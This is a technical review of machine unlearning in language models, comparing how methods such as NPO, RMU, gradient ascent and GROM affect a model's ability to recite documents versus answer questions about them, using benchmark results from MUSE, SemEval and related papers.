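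RMU was among the more successful methods when tested with direct questions alone, which recovered only one of 25 facts. Adding indirect questions raised the total to 20, and adding reverse questions raised it to all 25. Gradient difference did much better on the added questions, but it also damaged other knowledge, lowering the model's score on questions about things it was supposed to remember from 51% to 24%.

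Adding reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the unlearning data improved most methods. With NPO, the share of facts that reverse questions could elicit fell from 92% to 0%. With RMU, it fell only to 96%. After unlearning all four topics in turn, Peleg and colleagues also tried role-playing prompts and questions in French and Spanish. These added at most two percentage points to the share of facts elicited, so the original 45 variants seem to elicit most of the facts that can still be drawn from a model.

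Worst-case scoring makes sense for privacy, since leaking someone's medical history once in 45 attempts is still a leak. But it also gives the model 45 chances to guess each fact. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of being right, the model would answer correctly at least once for about 60% of the facts. Reverse questions are especially easy to guess. NASA lost only two shuttles, and the model is supposed to keep its other knowledge about *Challenger*, so it could name the right one without remembering the 73 seconds. SUITE has no retrained model for measuring how often this happens, because the model learned about these events from an unknown number of documents during pretraining.

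A user may also be able to work out a forgotten fact from others the model still knows. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that no longer says Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. To find such connections, they take related facts from a public database and ask the model whether each one is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the choices. They keep a fact if the model chooses "Yes" with low enough uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p over the three choices and set the limit at 1, the value for a model split evenly between "Yes" and one other choice. A stronger language model then judges whether the forgotten fact follows from the ones they kept.

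With this method, Wei and colleagues found that standard tests overestimate how well unlearning works. But their test is stricter than comparison with a retrained model. If the facts about craters come from documents in the retain set, a model that never saw the forget set could make the same inference and so fail their test.

### Unlearning some questions and testing others

Many researchers make a model unlearn a fact by training it on questions about that fact, so the model may learn to avoid those questions and still know the answer. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested for this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and "assertion–reason", in which the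 model judges two statements and whether one explains the other. They split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims, had the model unlearn one set, and tested it on both.

These are the exact-match scores for the computer science claims, using gradient difference on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model:

| Questions used for unlearning | Score on set 1 | Score on set 2 |
|---|---|---|
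| **None** | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| **Set 1** | 58.2% | 88.2% |
| **Set 2** | 78.4% | 83.6% |

Unlearning set 1 lowered the model's score on those questions by 36 points and barely changed its score on the other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress answers to particular questions and leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. The last row does not fit this conclusion well, because unlearning set 2 lowered the score on set 1 by more than the score on set 2. But most of their other results with gradient difference do fit. For example, unlearning set 2 in a Llama model lowered its score on that set from 77.6% to 37.9%, and its score on set 1 only from 93.7% to 88.8%.

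Forgetting did carry over from one set of questions to the other in some experiments. When the researchers used NPO with ordinary training on the retain set to unlearn set 1 of the medical questions, the Llama model's score fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also dropped from 64.8% to 47.3%, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage to the model.

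It is hard to say how much of this knowledge came from the papers. One claim is that further training on English job titles makes a multilingual model better at ranking job skills in English and worse in other languages. Someone who knows a little about machine learning could guess that without reading the paper. To check for a simpler kind of guessing, Paul and colleagues put the choices of ten multiple-choice questions in every possible order, which gave 240 versions. The model answered 94.6% of them correctly before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards, so it was not just choosing answers by their position. The model also gave much higher probability to their benchmark samples than to samples from papers published after its training data was collected. But they had kept only questions that the model could already answer, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

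The format of the questions also affected how much a model seemed to have forgotten. After unlearning, models made more mistakes on true-or-false and assertion–reason questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions about the same claims.

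## Why can a model have one ability without the other?

A regurgitation prompt repeats the words that came before the missing text in training, while a question may share little more than a name with the document. A model can learn to produce a fact from one kind of prompt and not from the other.

### Reciting a text without answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per fact and about 50 templates for each fact. One biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and uses "she" from then on.

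The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies, showing it each one 540 times. In the basic version, each person had a single biography and the facts always came in the same order. The model memorized the texts and predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy.

They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" When they asked about the other half, whose biographies the model had also memorized, it got only 9.7% right. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

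Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and kept the model and training settings the same:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| **One, in the standard order** | 9.7% |
| **One, with its sentences shuffled** | 4.4% |
| **Five, in different wordings but the same order** | 41% |
| **Five, with the same sentences in different orders** | 70% |
| **Five, in different wordings and orders** | 96.6% |

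Shuffling each person's facts once did not help, because the model still saw them in only one order, and the birth date no longer always followed the name. Translating the biographies into French to add variety raised the score to about 40%.

The model could also learn to answer questions with only one fixed biography per person, if it saw questions early enough. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people, and it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It first learned the answers to its training questions, then gradually connected them to the biographies, and only later could do the same for people it had seen no questions about. The researchers compare this to a student who studies past exam papers before reading the textbook. Questions made up about 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

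### Where the model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's activations, to find out what the varied biographies had changed. They fed a biography into the trained model and applied the probes at six points, each just before one of the facts.

With one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the text that came before it, including the birth date, home town and university. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out that text. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes identified all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. The model had tied the facts to the name, which came first in every version.

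The researchers also ran probes on the name alone, without the biography. The more facts that could be recovered with these probes, the more questions the model could answer after fine-tuning.

A model that had memorized only one version of the accordion story might have learned to write "Tarnow Falls" only after the words "in a shop behind the bus station in". It would write the town when given the start of the sentence, but not when asked "In which town did Desmond Fyle repair accordions?", because the question does not contain those words.

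### Does this happen in larger models?

The biography models were small and trained only on biographies. Companies need to remove documents from models trained on much of the web, and Allen-Zhu and Li found a reason to expect a smaller gap in those models. They added 100,000 more people to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about these new people only. Its accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each of them still had just one shuffled biography. The model seems to have learned from the new people's biographies to attach facts to names in general. The extra text had to be similar to the original biographies, since general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

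Results from a pretrained model are consistent with this. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented family facts, such as who someone's father was, with one sentence for each fact. The model then gave the correct word an average probability of 95% in the sentences it had trained on and 47% in rewordings it had not seen. Training on three wordings of each fact raised the average for unseen rewordings to 68%. The model's recall still depended on the wording, but much less than in the biography models.

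Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and others found a similar effect with longer texts. For *FictionalQA* (2025), they had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in structured fact sheets and in ordinary documents, such as news articles and blog posts. They then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on 5% invented text and 95% web text. Models trained on the fact sheets memorized them almost perfectly, but improved less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the varied documents. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because there were only 100 fact sheets and the models saw each one far more often than each document.

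The largest models can also fail to answer questions about facts they can produce when given the text that leads up to them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the article text that preceded each one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could then supply 95–98% of the facts. When asked about the facts without the article text, and without reasoning step by step before answering, they failed on 25–33%.

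Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A model got credit for having stored a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks with the article text, but to count as knowing the fact, it had to answer all four questions, including two reverse questions, without the text. The article may also have contained clues. Still, when the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, so the weights did contain many of those facts.

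In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Dai, Rao and others tested more directly whether a model can store a fact but fail to use it to answer a question. They fine-tuned six models on pairs of facts, for example that embryos express a certain gene and that a certain drug targets this gene. The models recalled single facts at least 97% of the time, but were right only 5–18% of the time when a question required combining two. When the researchers copied the activations for the name in the question from one layer of the model to another, accuracy rose to 18–54%, although this added no new information. They chose the most effective layers after seeing the results, so the higher figures are an upper limit. The experiment also compares simple questions with harder ones, rather than questions with recitation.

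### Answering questions without reciting the text

Models usually need to see a passage many times before they can recite it. Huang and colleagues inserted new passages into a model's training data once each and measured how much it could reproduce. With 128 examples in each training step, a 6.9-billion-parameter model recited an average of only 12 tokens at its peak. The number fell as they increased the examples per step, and the model's original pretraining had used 1,024. They also examined passages that such a model recited after ordinary pretraining even though they seemed to be rare in the data. Most were templates, number sequences or slight variants of common text.

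A model can learn a fact without seeing any one text repeatedly. If 300 newspapers report a minister's resignation in their own words, a model trained once on each article gets 300 chances to learn who resigned but only one chance to learn each article's wording. It may then correctly answer a question about who resigned but be unable to continue any of the articles word for word.

The models in *FictionalQA* went through such a stage. Their multiple-choice scores rose during the first 500 training steps, after fewer than five passes through the documents, when even the strongest models could not yet recite all of the endings. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed to skip this stage and go straight to memorizing the wording.

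The rise in scores is harder to interpret because the models improved almost as much on questions about invented events left out of training as on questions about the events included in it. The models may have learned what kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help them choose among four options without knowing the facts.

The model trained on the varied biographies answered 96.6% of the questions, but it had also memorized the biographies' wording. This shows that variety makes facts easier to retrieve, but not that it prevents recitation.

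### How a model recites a passage

When a model recites a passage, it predicts many of the tokens from nearby words, much as it would in any sentence, rather than looking up the passage as a whole. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one prompt token with activations from unrelated text, then checking whether the next memorized token changed. Many tokens, especially later in the passage, did not depend on the prompt in this way. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening one.

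The researchers also copied activations from a model that had memorized the passages into a nearly identical model that had never seen them. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own weights, learned entirely from other text, for the next part of the calculation. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model memorizes some parts of a passage and fills in the rest with its general ability to write.

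These experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, though some of the patterns also appeared in one with 6.9 billion. The results help explain why one wrong word can throw off the rest of a recitation, while the model can state a single fact by getting only a few tokens right.

### Removing recitation from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that recitation and factual recall depend on only some of the same weights, so removing one ability need not remove the other.

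Merullo and colleagues' method uses curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For any one memorized passage, the loss rises steeply in a few directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the average loss over a large amount of text is nearly flat along them. It remains steep along directions that the model uses for many kinds of text. The researchers removed the flatter components from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. They did not need a forget set, although they used some memorized passages to choose the layers.

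Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized web passages exactly. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| **Logical reasoning** | 95–106% |
| **Questions with the source text supplied** | 93–99% |
| **Factual questions from memory** | 74–86% |
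| **Arithmetic** | 66–74% |
| **Reciting memorized text** | 3–16% |

The model lost most of its ability to recite but kept roughly three quarters or more of its ability to answer factual questions. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The factual questions came from general benchmarks, so the experiment does not show whether the model still knew the facts in the passages it had stopped reciting.

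Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. A fact that a model has seen in only a few texts may depend on the same narrowly used weights as recitation. If so, removing the wording of a private letter would be more likely to remove its facts than removing the wording of a news report whose facts appear in hundreds of other articles.

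Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal also separated recitation from other abilities by switching off attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, in a model's highest layers. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), this reduced recitation while preserving the model's performance.

### What this predicts for unlearning

Gradient ascent on the accordion story lowers the probability of "Tarnow Falls" after the story's words "behind the bus station in". The knowledge test depends on the probability of the same name after a question about Desmond Fyle. Because both probabilities come from the same weights, lowering one may lower the other, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

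NPO has the same weakness, and it also slows down once the text as a whole has become unlikely. Suppose ten tokens of the story each fall from a probability of 90% to 10% and the rest stay the same. The whole text is then about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times less likely. With β set to 0.1, the weight on further updates falls from 1 to 0.2. The ten tokens could all be ordinary words such as "shop" and "opened", so the model might stop reciting the story well before NPO had made the name of the town much less likely.

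Conversely, a model trained to stop answering questions about a document could still be able to recite it. In the models that had seen one fixed biography per person, recall of the employer depended on the preceding sentences and hardly at all on the name. Training such a model to stop answering "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" would weaken the link between her name and her employer, which the model did not use to recite the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test unlearning, so this is an inference from how their models learned.

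Experiments with several languages support the idea that unlearning stays close to the words used for it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B in English, Chinese and Russian, then unlearned in one language at a time:

| Language of the questions | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English | Change after unlearning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
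| **English** | 97 | −93 | −10 |
| **Chinese** | 97 | −9 | −87 |
| **Russian** | 87 | −4 | −2 |

The model had trained in each language separately, which may have helped the facts remain in the other two. But *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, which learned its facts in ordinary pretraining. Unlearning a simple fact in English had about half as much effect in languages with similar words, and little effect in Russian or Portuguese. The paper also cites earlier work in which removing facts about "cheese" did not affect "fromage".

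Rewording within one language can have a similar effect. For *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), researchers made Llama 2 7B unlearn facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model still gave paraphrases of the forgotten answers an average probability of up to 17.48%. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares types of paraphrase and finds that those that leave an answer most accessible often change how the answer is requested.

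None of these experiments measured both recitation and question answering on the same unlearned documents. They show that unlearning often fails to carry over from one wording to another, and a question about a passage is worded differently from the passage itself. The results of the two tests should differ less when the passage and the question have more in common. If a model associates a fact with a person's name, it may recall the fact from the name in both tests, and a method that breaks this association could affect both results.

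### How the original wording affects unlearning

If the way a model learns a fact determines how it can retrieve that fact, the wording of the training text should also affect how hard the fact is to remove. Wu and colleagues tested this with 862 invented facts about 100 people. They fine-tuned models on the same facts in different forms, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then unlearned 100 of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, using sentences the models had not trained on.

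They measured knowledge as the probability of the correct word in further unseen sentences. For each method, they increased the strength of unlearning in steps and plotted how much of the retained knowledge survived against how much of the targeted knowledge did. Their score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge faded at the same rate, and a higher score means that unlearning was more selective. These are the results for gradient ascent with one sentence per fact:

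| Training text | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| **One wording of every fact** | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| **Three wordings of the facts to forget, one of the rest** | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| **Three wordings of the facts to keep, one of the rest** | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| **Three wordings of every fact** | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Facts were harder to remove selectively when only those facts had appeared in several wordings. Rewording every fact made unlearning slightly more selective for Llama and clearly more selective for Gemma. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to organize its knowledge better, so an unlearning method can target one fact without disturbing others.

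Repetition is another possible explanation, because a fact with three wordings appeared three times in each pass through the training data and a fact with one wording appeared once. Some of the differences were also small. On a second set of facts, about invented authors, giving three wordings to the facts to forget lowered the score by only 0.01.

The researchers then combined each person's facts into paragraphs, which are closer to real documents. When they tried to remove single facts and keep the rest of the paragraph, the scores fell to 0.50 for Llama and 0.47 for Gemma, so the models lost the facts they were supposed to keep about as fast as the others. Removing everything about a person raised the scores to 0.56 and 0.55. Putting each fact in its own sentence raised them to 0.61 and 0.57, even when the researchers removed only some of a paragraph's facts.

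## What happens when unlearned models take both tests?

Unlearning usually removes a model's ability to recite a document more completely than its ability to answer questions about it. A few results show the opposite, but they are harder to interpret. Many unlearned models appear on both tests to have forgotten the document, often because unlearning has also damaged knowledge they were supposed to keep.

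### Eight methods on MUSE

Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods when they introduced MUSE in 2024. They ran gradient ascent and NPO alone, with ordinary training on the retain set ("retain training"), and with a penalty for drifting from the target model's predictions there ("drift penalty"). The other two methods were task vectors and MUSE's version of "Who's Harry Potter". The "retained" columns show how well each model answered questions about the retain set:

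| | News: regurgitation | News: knowledge | News: retained | Books: regurgitation | Books: knowledge | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target model** | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| **Retrained model** | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| **Gradient ascent** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Gradient ascent, retain training** | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
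| **Gradient ascent, drift penalty** | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| **NPO** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **NPO, retain training** | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| **NPO, drift penalty** | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| **Task vectors** | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| **Who's Harry Potter** | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The raw scores of the two tests are hard to compare because the retrained model scores differently on each. It helps to calculate how much of what the model gained from the forget set is left after unlearning:

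share left = (unlearned score − retrained score) / (target score − retrained score)

A share of 100% means unlearning changed nothing, 0% means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and a negative share means the unlearned model scores lower than the retrained one. Lee and colleagues did not calculate this share, but it can be calculated from their scores.

Training on the novels raised the model's regurgitation score by 85.5 points and its knowledge score by 30.5 points. After unlearning with "Who's Harry Potter", 3.7 points (4%) of the regurgitation gain and 26.8 points (88%) of the knowledge gain remained. The model had almost stopped reciting the novels but could answer questions about them nearly as well as before. Its score on the retain set fell by only 3.3 points, so it was still working normally.

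NPO with retain training gave a similar split on the news articles, where the share left was −52% for regurgitation and 70% for knowledge. The model's continuations overlapped less with the real articles than those of a model that had never seen them, but it still answered many of the questions it could answer only because it had been trained on those articles.

Lee and colleagues report each score as a percentage above or below the retrained model's. By that measure, "Who's Harry Potter" is 25% too high on regurgitation and 93% too high on knowledge. The 25% makes a small remainder look large because it is 3.7 points divided by the retrained model's 14.3, rather than by the 85.5 points that unlearning had to remove.

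The knowledge scores come from only 100 questions per collection, but the small sample alone does not explain the gaps. Across the 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's score, the share of knowledge left ranges from 84% to 90% for "Who's Harry Potter" on the books, and from 62% to 75% for NPO with retain training on the news. The other scores in the calculation also have sampling errors, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

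The eight methods and two collections give 16 results. If a model passes a test when less than 10% of the original gain is left, they fall into the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Answers questions about the documents | Does not answer them |
|---|---|---|
| **Continues the text** | 4 results: task vectors on both collections, and gradient ascent and NPO with a drift penalty on the news | None |
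| **Does not continue it** | 2 results: NPO with retain training on the news, and "Who's Harry Potter" on the books | The other 10 results |

In all ten results in the bottom right, which look like successes, the model lost at least a third of its score on the retain set. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO scored 0 on everything. The least damaged of the ten models was the one trained to forget the books using NPO with a drift penalty. Its score on questions about the fan wiki fell from 66.9 to 44.6.

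Some of the knowledge loss in the other results may also have been general damage to the model. On the news articles, NPO with retain training removed the wording of the forget set, but it lowered the score on questions about the retain set by 14.7 points, more than the 9.3-point drop on questions about the forget set.

Four of the eight methods had different results on the books and the news articles. The "Who's Harry Potter" method left 88% of the knowledge from the books but reduced knowledge of the news articles to below the retrained model's level. It also cut the retained score for the news by about half.

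### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 report both MUSE tests, and the gap is still there. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, give the clearest example. They applied SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does without the comparison to the target model, to the Harry Potter books with a drift penalty:

| | Regurgitation | Knowledge | Retained |
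|---|---|---|---|
| **Target model** | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| **Retrained model** | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| **SimNPO, drift penalty** | 13.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 |

The unlearned model scored almost the same on the regurgitation test as a model never trained on the books, but on the knowledge test it kept about 99% of the target model's gain from training on them. Its performance on the retain set barely dropped, so an evaluator who used only the regurgitation test would have called the unlearning nearly perfect.

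Zare Zade and colleagues propose a different method, attention smoothing, which is meant to remove facts more directly. When a model predicts a word, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the prediction. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)), where Q and K are sets of numbers calculated from the tokens, d is a fixed size, and τ is normally 1. Raising τ makes the weights more equal, so the model relies less on a few informative words, such as a person's name.

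The researchers tested this on answers about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. As τ rose, the loss increased much more for words that carried facts than for grammatical words such as "is" and "the". They therefore make a copy of the target model with a higher τ and train the original to imitate the copy's predictions on the forget set. This is meant to remove the facts while leaving the model able to write grammatical sentences.

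*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a small language model to design the unlearning method. The small model writes candidate loss functions as short programs. EvoMU unlearns a model with each one, scores the results for forgetting and for retained knowledge, and has the small model revise the best candidates. Each search tries 65 loss functions.

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, avoid training altogether and calculate a single change to a layer's weights. The change, P, is the one that minimizes

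(w_r / r) ‖P X_r‖² + (w_f / s) ‖P X_f − D‖² + μ ‖P‖²

X_r holds the layer's inputs for r tokens of the retain set, X_f holds its inputs for s tokens of the forget set, and w_r, w_f and μ are settings. The first term keeps the layer's output on the retain set the same, the second shifts its output on the forget set by a chosen amount D, and the third keeps the change small. This problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes seconds.

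D is chosen to make each word of the forget set less likely, in proportion to a weight of max(0, 1 − a/b), where a is how often the word occurs in the retain set and b is how often it occurs in the forget set. A word equally common in both, such as "the", has a weight of about 0. If the accordion story were in the forget set, "Tarnow" would probably have a weight of 1.

These are the shares left for the three methods, calculated from each paper's own target and retrained models. The version of attention smoothing shown here includes a drift penalty:

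| | Regurgitation left | Knowledge left | Retained score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News: attention smoothing** | −30% | 44% | 55.5 → 52.2 |
| **News: EvoMU** | −6% | 61% | 54.3 → 48.0 |
| **News: GROM** | −14% | −31% | 54.3 → 26.4 |
| **Books: attention smoothing** | −11% | −10% | 69.1 → 62.5 |
| **Books: EvoMU** | −17% | −73% | 67.0 → 53.6 |
| **Books: GROM** | −14% | 27% | 67.0 → 65.6 |

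All three methods brought recitation below the retrained model's level on both collections. But on the news collection, attention smoothing and EvoMU left about half of the knowledge. GROM removed the knowledge, but the retained score also fell by half. EvoMU's search favoured loss functions that scored well on forgetting, yet even the best one it found left 61% of the knowledge.

Unlearning the books was easier. Attention smoothing passed both tests and lost only 6.6 points on the retain set, which is closer to the ideal than any of the 2024 results. GROM kept its retain-set score almost intact but left about a quarter of the knowledge, perhaps partly because of its weighting. The names of characters and spells appear in both the novels and the fan wiki, so GROM would give many of them a low weight and leave them alone. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Jiang and colleagues found that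 many of MUSE's questions about the books concern facts that are also in the retain set.

RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector, also came near the retrained model on both tests. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests RMU on the books and reports scores of 17.7 for regurgitation and 26.9 for knowledge, compared with 14.2 and 29.2 for the retrained model. The score on the retain set fell from 66.9 to 53.2. The paper's own method, which moves activations toward those of similar text in the retain set, did only slightly better than RMU, scoring 26.6 on knowledge and 55.4 on the retain set.

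### How much depends on the settings

Different papers often report different results for the same method. All three of these runs used the MUSE news articles:

| NPO on the news articles | Regurgitation | Knowledge | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee and colleagues, retain training** | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| **Batorski and colleagues** | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| **Zare Zade and colleagues, retain training** | 33.7 | 54.3 | 50.5 |

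The regurgitation scores differ by more than 32 points, but the knowledge scores differ by less than 3. The two runs that nearly eliminated recitation removed no more knowledge of the forgotten articles than the third. Relative to each paper's own target model, those two runs also lost 10 to 12 more points on the retain set than the third.

Results on the books vary between papers on both tests. For NPO with a drift penalty, Lee and colleagues report 17.0 on regurgitation and 25.0 on knowledge, while Zare Zade and colleagues report 54.4 and 36.7. SimNPO left knowledge of the books untouched in the example above, but when Batorski and colleagues ran it, it scored 0 on both tests and the retained score fell from 67.0 to 48.3.

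One likely reason is that researchers stop unlearning at different points. Lee and colleagues allowed gradient ascent and NPO up to ten passes through the data, but stopped after the first pass in which the retained score was below the retrained model's. The target model started 0.2 points above that limit on the news and 7.6 points below it on the books, so most of these runs probably ended after a single pass. A different stopping rule could have moved a model from one outcome to another.

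Model size also affects how much a model forgets. For the SemEval competition, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran four standard methods with the same settings on both of their target models. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot too much, and the 1-billion-parameter model forgot too little.

Because of these differences, a pair of scores from one run is weak evidence of how the method will perform with another model, dataset or stopping point.

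### The SemEval teams

The SemEval competition provides results from people who were trying to pass both tests at once. Ramakrishna and colleagues published separate scores for the five leading teams on the 7-billion-parameter model. Higher is better in every column, because they subtract the forget-set scores from 1:

| | Forget: regurgitation | Forget: knowledge | Retain: regurgitation | Retain: knowledge |
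|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories** | | | | |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.493 | 0.758 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.671 | 0.527 |
| YNU | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.896 | 0.967 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.594 | 0.415 | 0.485 | 0.582 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.502 | 0.330 |
| **Real biographies** | | | | |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.556 | 0.844 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.696 |
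| YNU | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.749 | 0.970 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.916 | 0.566 | 0.145 | 0.526 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.428 | 0.452 |

The first three teams scored above 0.9 on both forget-set tests for every type of document, including the invented biographies, which the table leaves out. All three combined some form of gradient ascent or NPO with training on the retain set. AILS-NTUA worked through the forget set in small chunks, each mixed with a larger amount of retained text. ZJUKLAB used different unlearning settings to produce two models, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merged them to balance the two. YNU trained the model on random tokens in place of the text to be forgotten, then alternated between gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

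These teams had an advantage over the methods in the MUSE experiments. They could develop their code on public documents of the same kinds as the private ones. Each team could also submit up to five versions, and only its best one counted.

The team Mr. Snuffleupagus applied a version of RMU to three layers, and its model also seems to have stopped reciting but kept the facts. The model scored 0.916 on the forgotten real biographies, which means its continuations had a word overlap of only 0.084 with the real text. Its knowledge score of 0.566 means it still answered 43% of the questions.

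But the retained biographies show nearly the same pattern. The model's overlap with their text was only 0.145, and it answered 53% of the questions about them. Unlearning had almost destroyed its ability to recite both sets of biographies and roughly halved its ability to answer questions about them. On the stories, it answered 58.5% of the questions about the forget set and 58.2% of those about the retain set. Most of the gap between the tests comes from damage to the whole model, which hurt recitation more than question answering.

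The target models had perfect scores on both tests before unlearning, so any shortfall on the retained documents is accidental damage. AILS-NTUA's model lost about half of its recitation of the retained stories but only a quarter of its correct answers. ZJUKLAB's model lost a third of its recitation and nearly half of its correct answers. It also kept more of its recitation than of its correct answers for both types of biography.

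However, the two scores are on different scales, so ZJUKLAB's result may not be a true reversal. A model that had never seen the stories would still score above 0 on ROUGE-L. If such a model scored 0.2, ZJUKLAB's 0.671 would mean that its model kept about 59% of its learned ability to recite the stories, not far from the 53% of questions it answered correctly. Exact match may also have understated what the model knew if unlearning changed how it phrased its answers.

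### Can a model lose the facts and keep the text?

None of the 16 results from the original MUSE experiments showed a model that could recite the documents but not answer questions about them. Researchers have since reported a few possible cases.

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, tested models on Harry Potter in two formats. They unlearned the books from Llama 3.2 3B and asked it questions, then gave it passages to complete. These are ROUGE-L scores out of 100, using MUSE's 100 questions for the forget set:

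| | Forget: questions | Forget: completion | Retain: questions | Retain: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before unlearning** | 32.1 | 26.5 | 84.3 | 65.8 |
| **SimNPO** | 17.6 | 31.3 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| **NPO** | 24.2 | 4.8 | 69.7 | 50.2 |
| **Refusal training** | 31.0 | 35.7 | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| **DUET** | 4.3 | 7.1 | 78.3 | 55.3 |

SimNPO cut the score on questions about Harry Potter by almost half, while the completion score rose slightly. But the score on questions about other subjects also fell by about half, and completion on other subjects hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the model became worse at answering questions of any kind. NPO, by contrast, lowered the completion score much more than the question-answering score.

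The completion test also did not measure recitation, because Zhong and colleagues made the passages by rewriting their questions. A model could complete a passage by knowing the fact, without remembering a sentence from the novels. The experiment shows that a test's format affects the result, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can recite a book whose contents it has forgotten.

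The format of the unlearning data also matters. DUET instructs a copy of the model to behave as if it had never known about Harry Potter, then trains the original model to imitate that copy without being given the instruction. Training on questions made the model forget on the completion test too, but lowered its completion score for other subjects by 10.5 points. Training on statements instead, with an instruction not to continue protected text, lowered the completion score to 1.6 for Harry Potter and raised it to 67.2 for other subjects.

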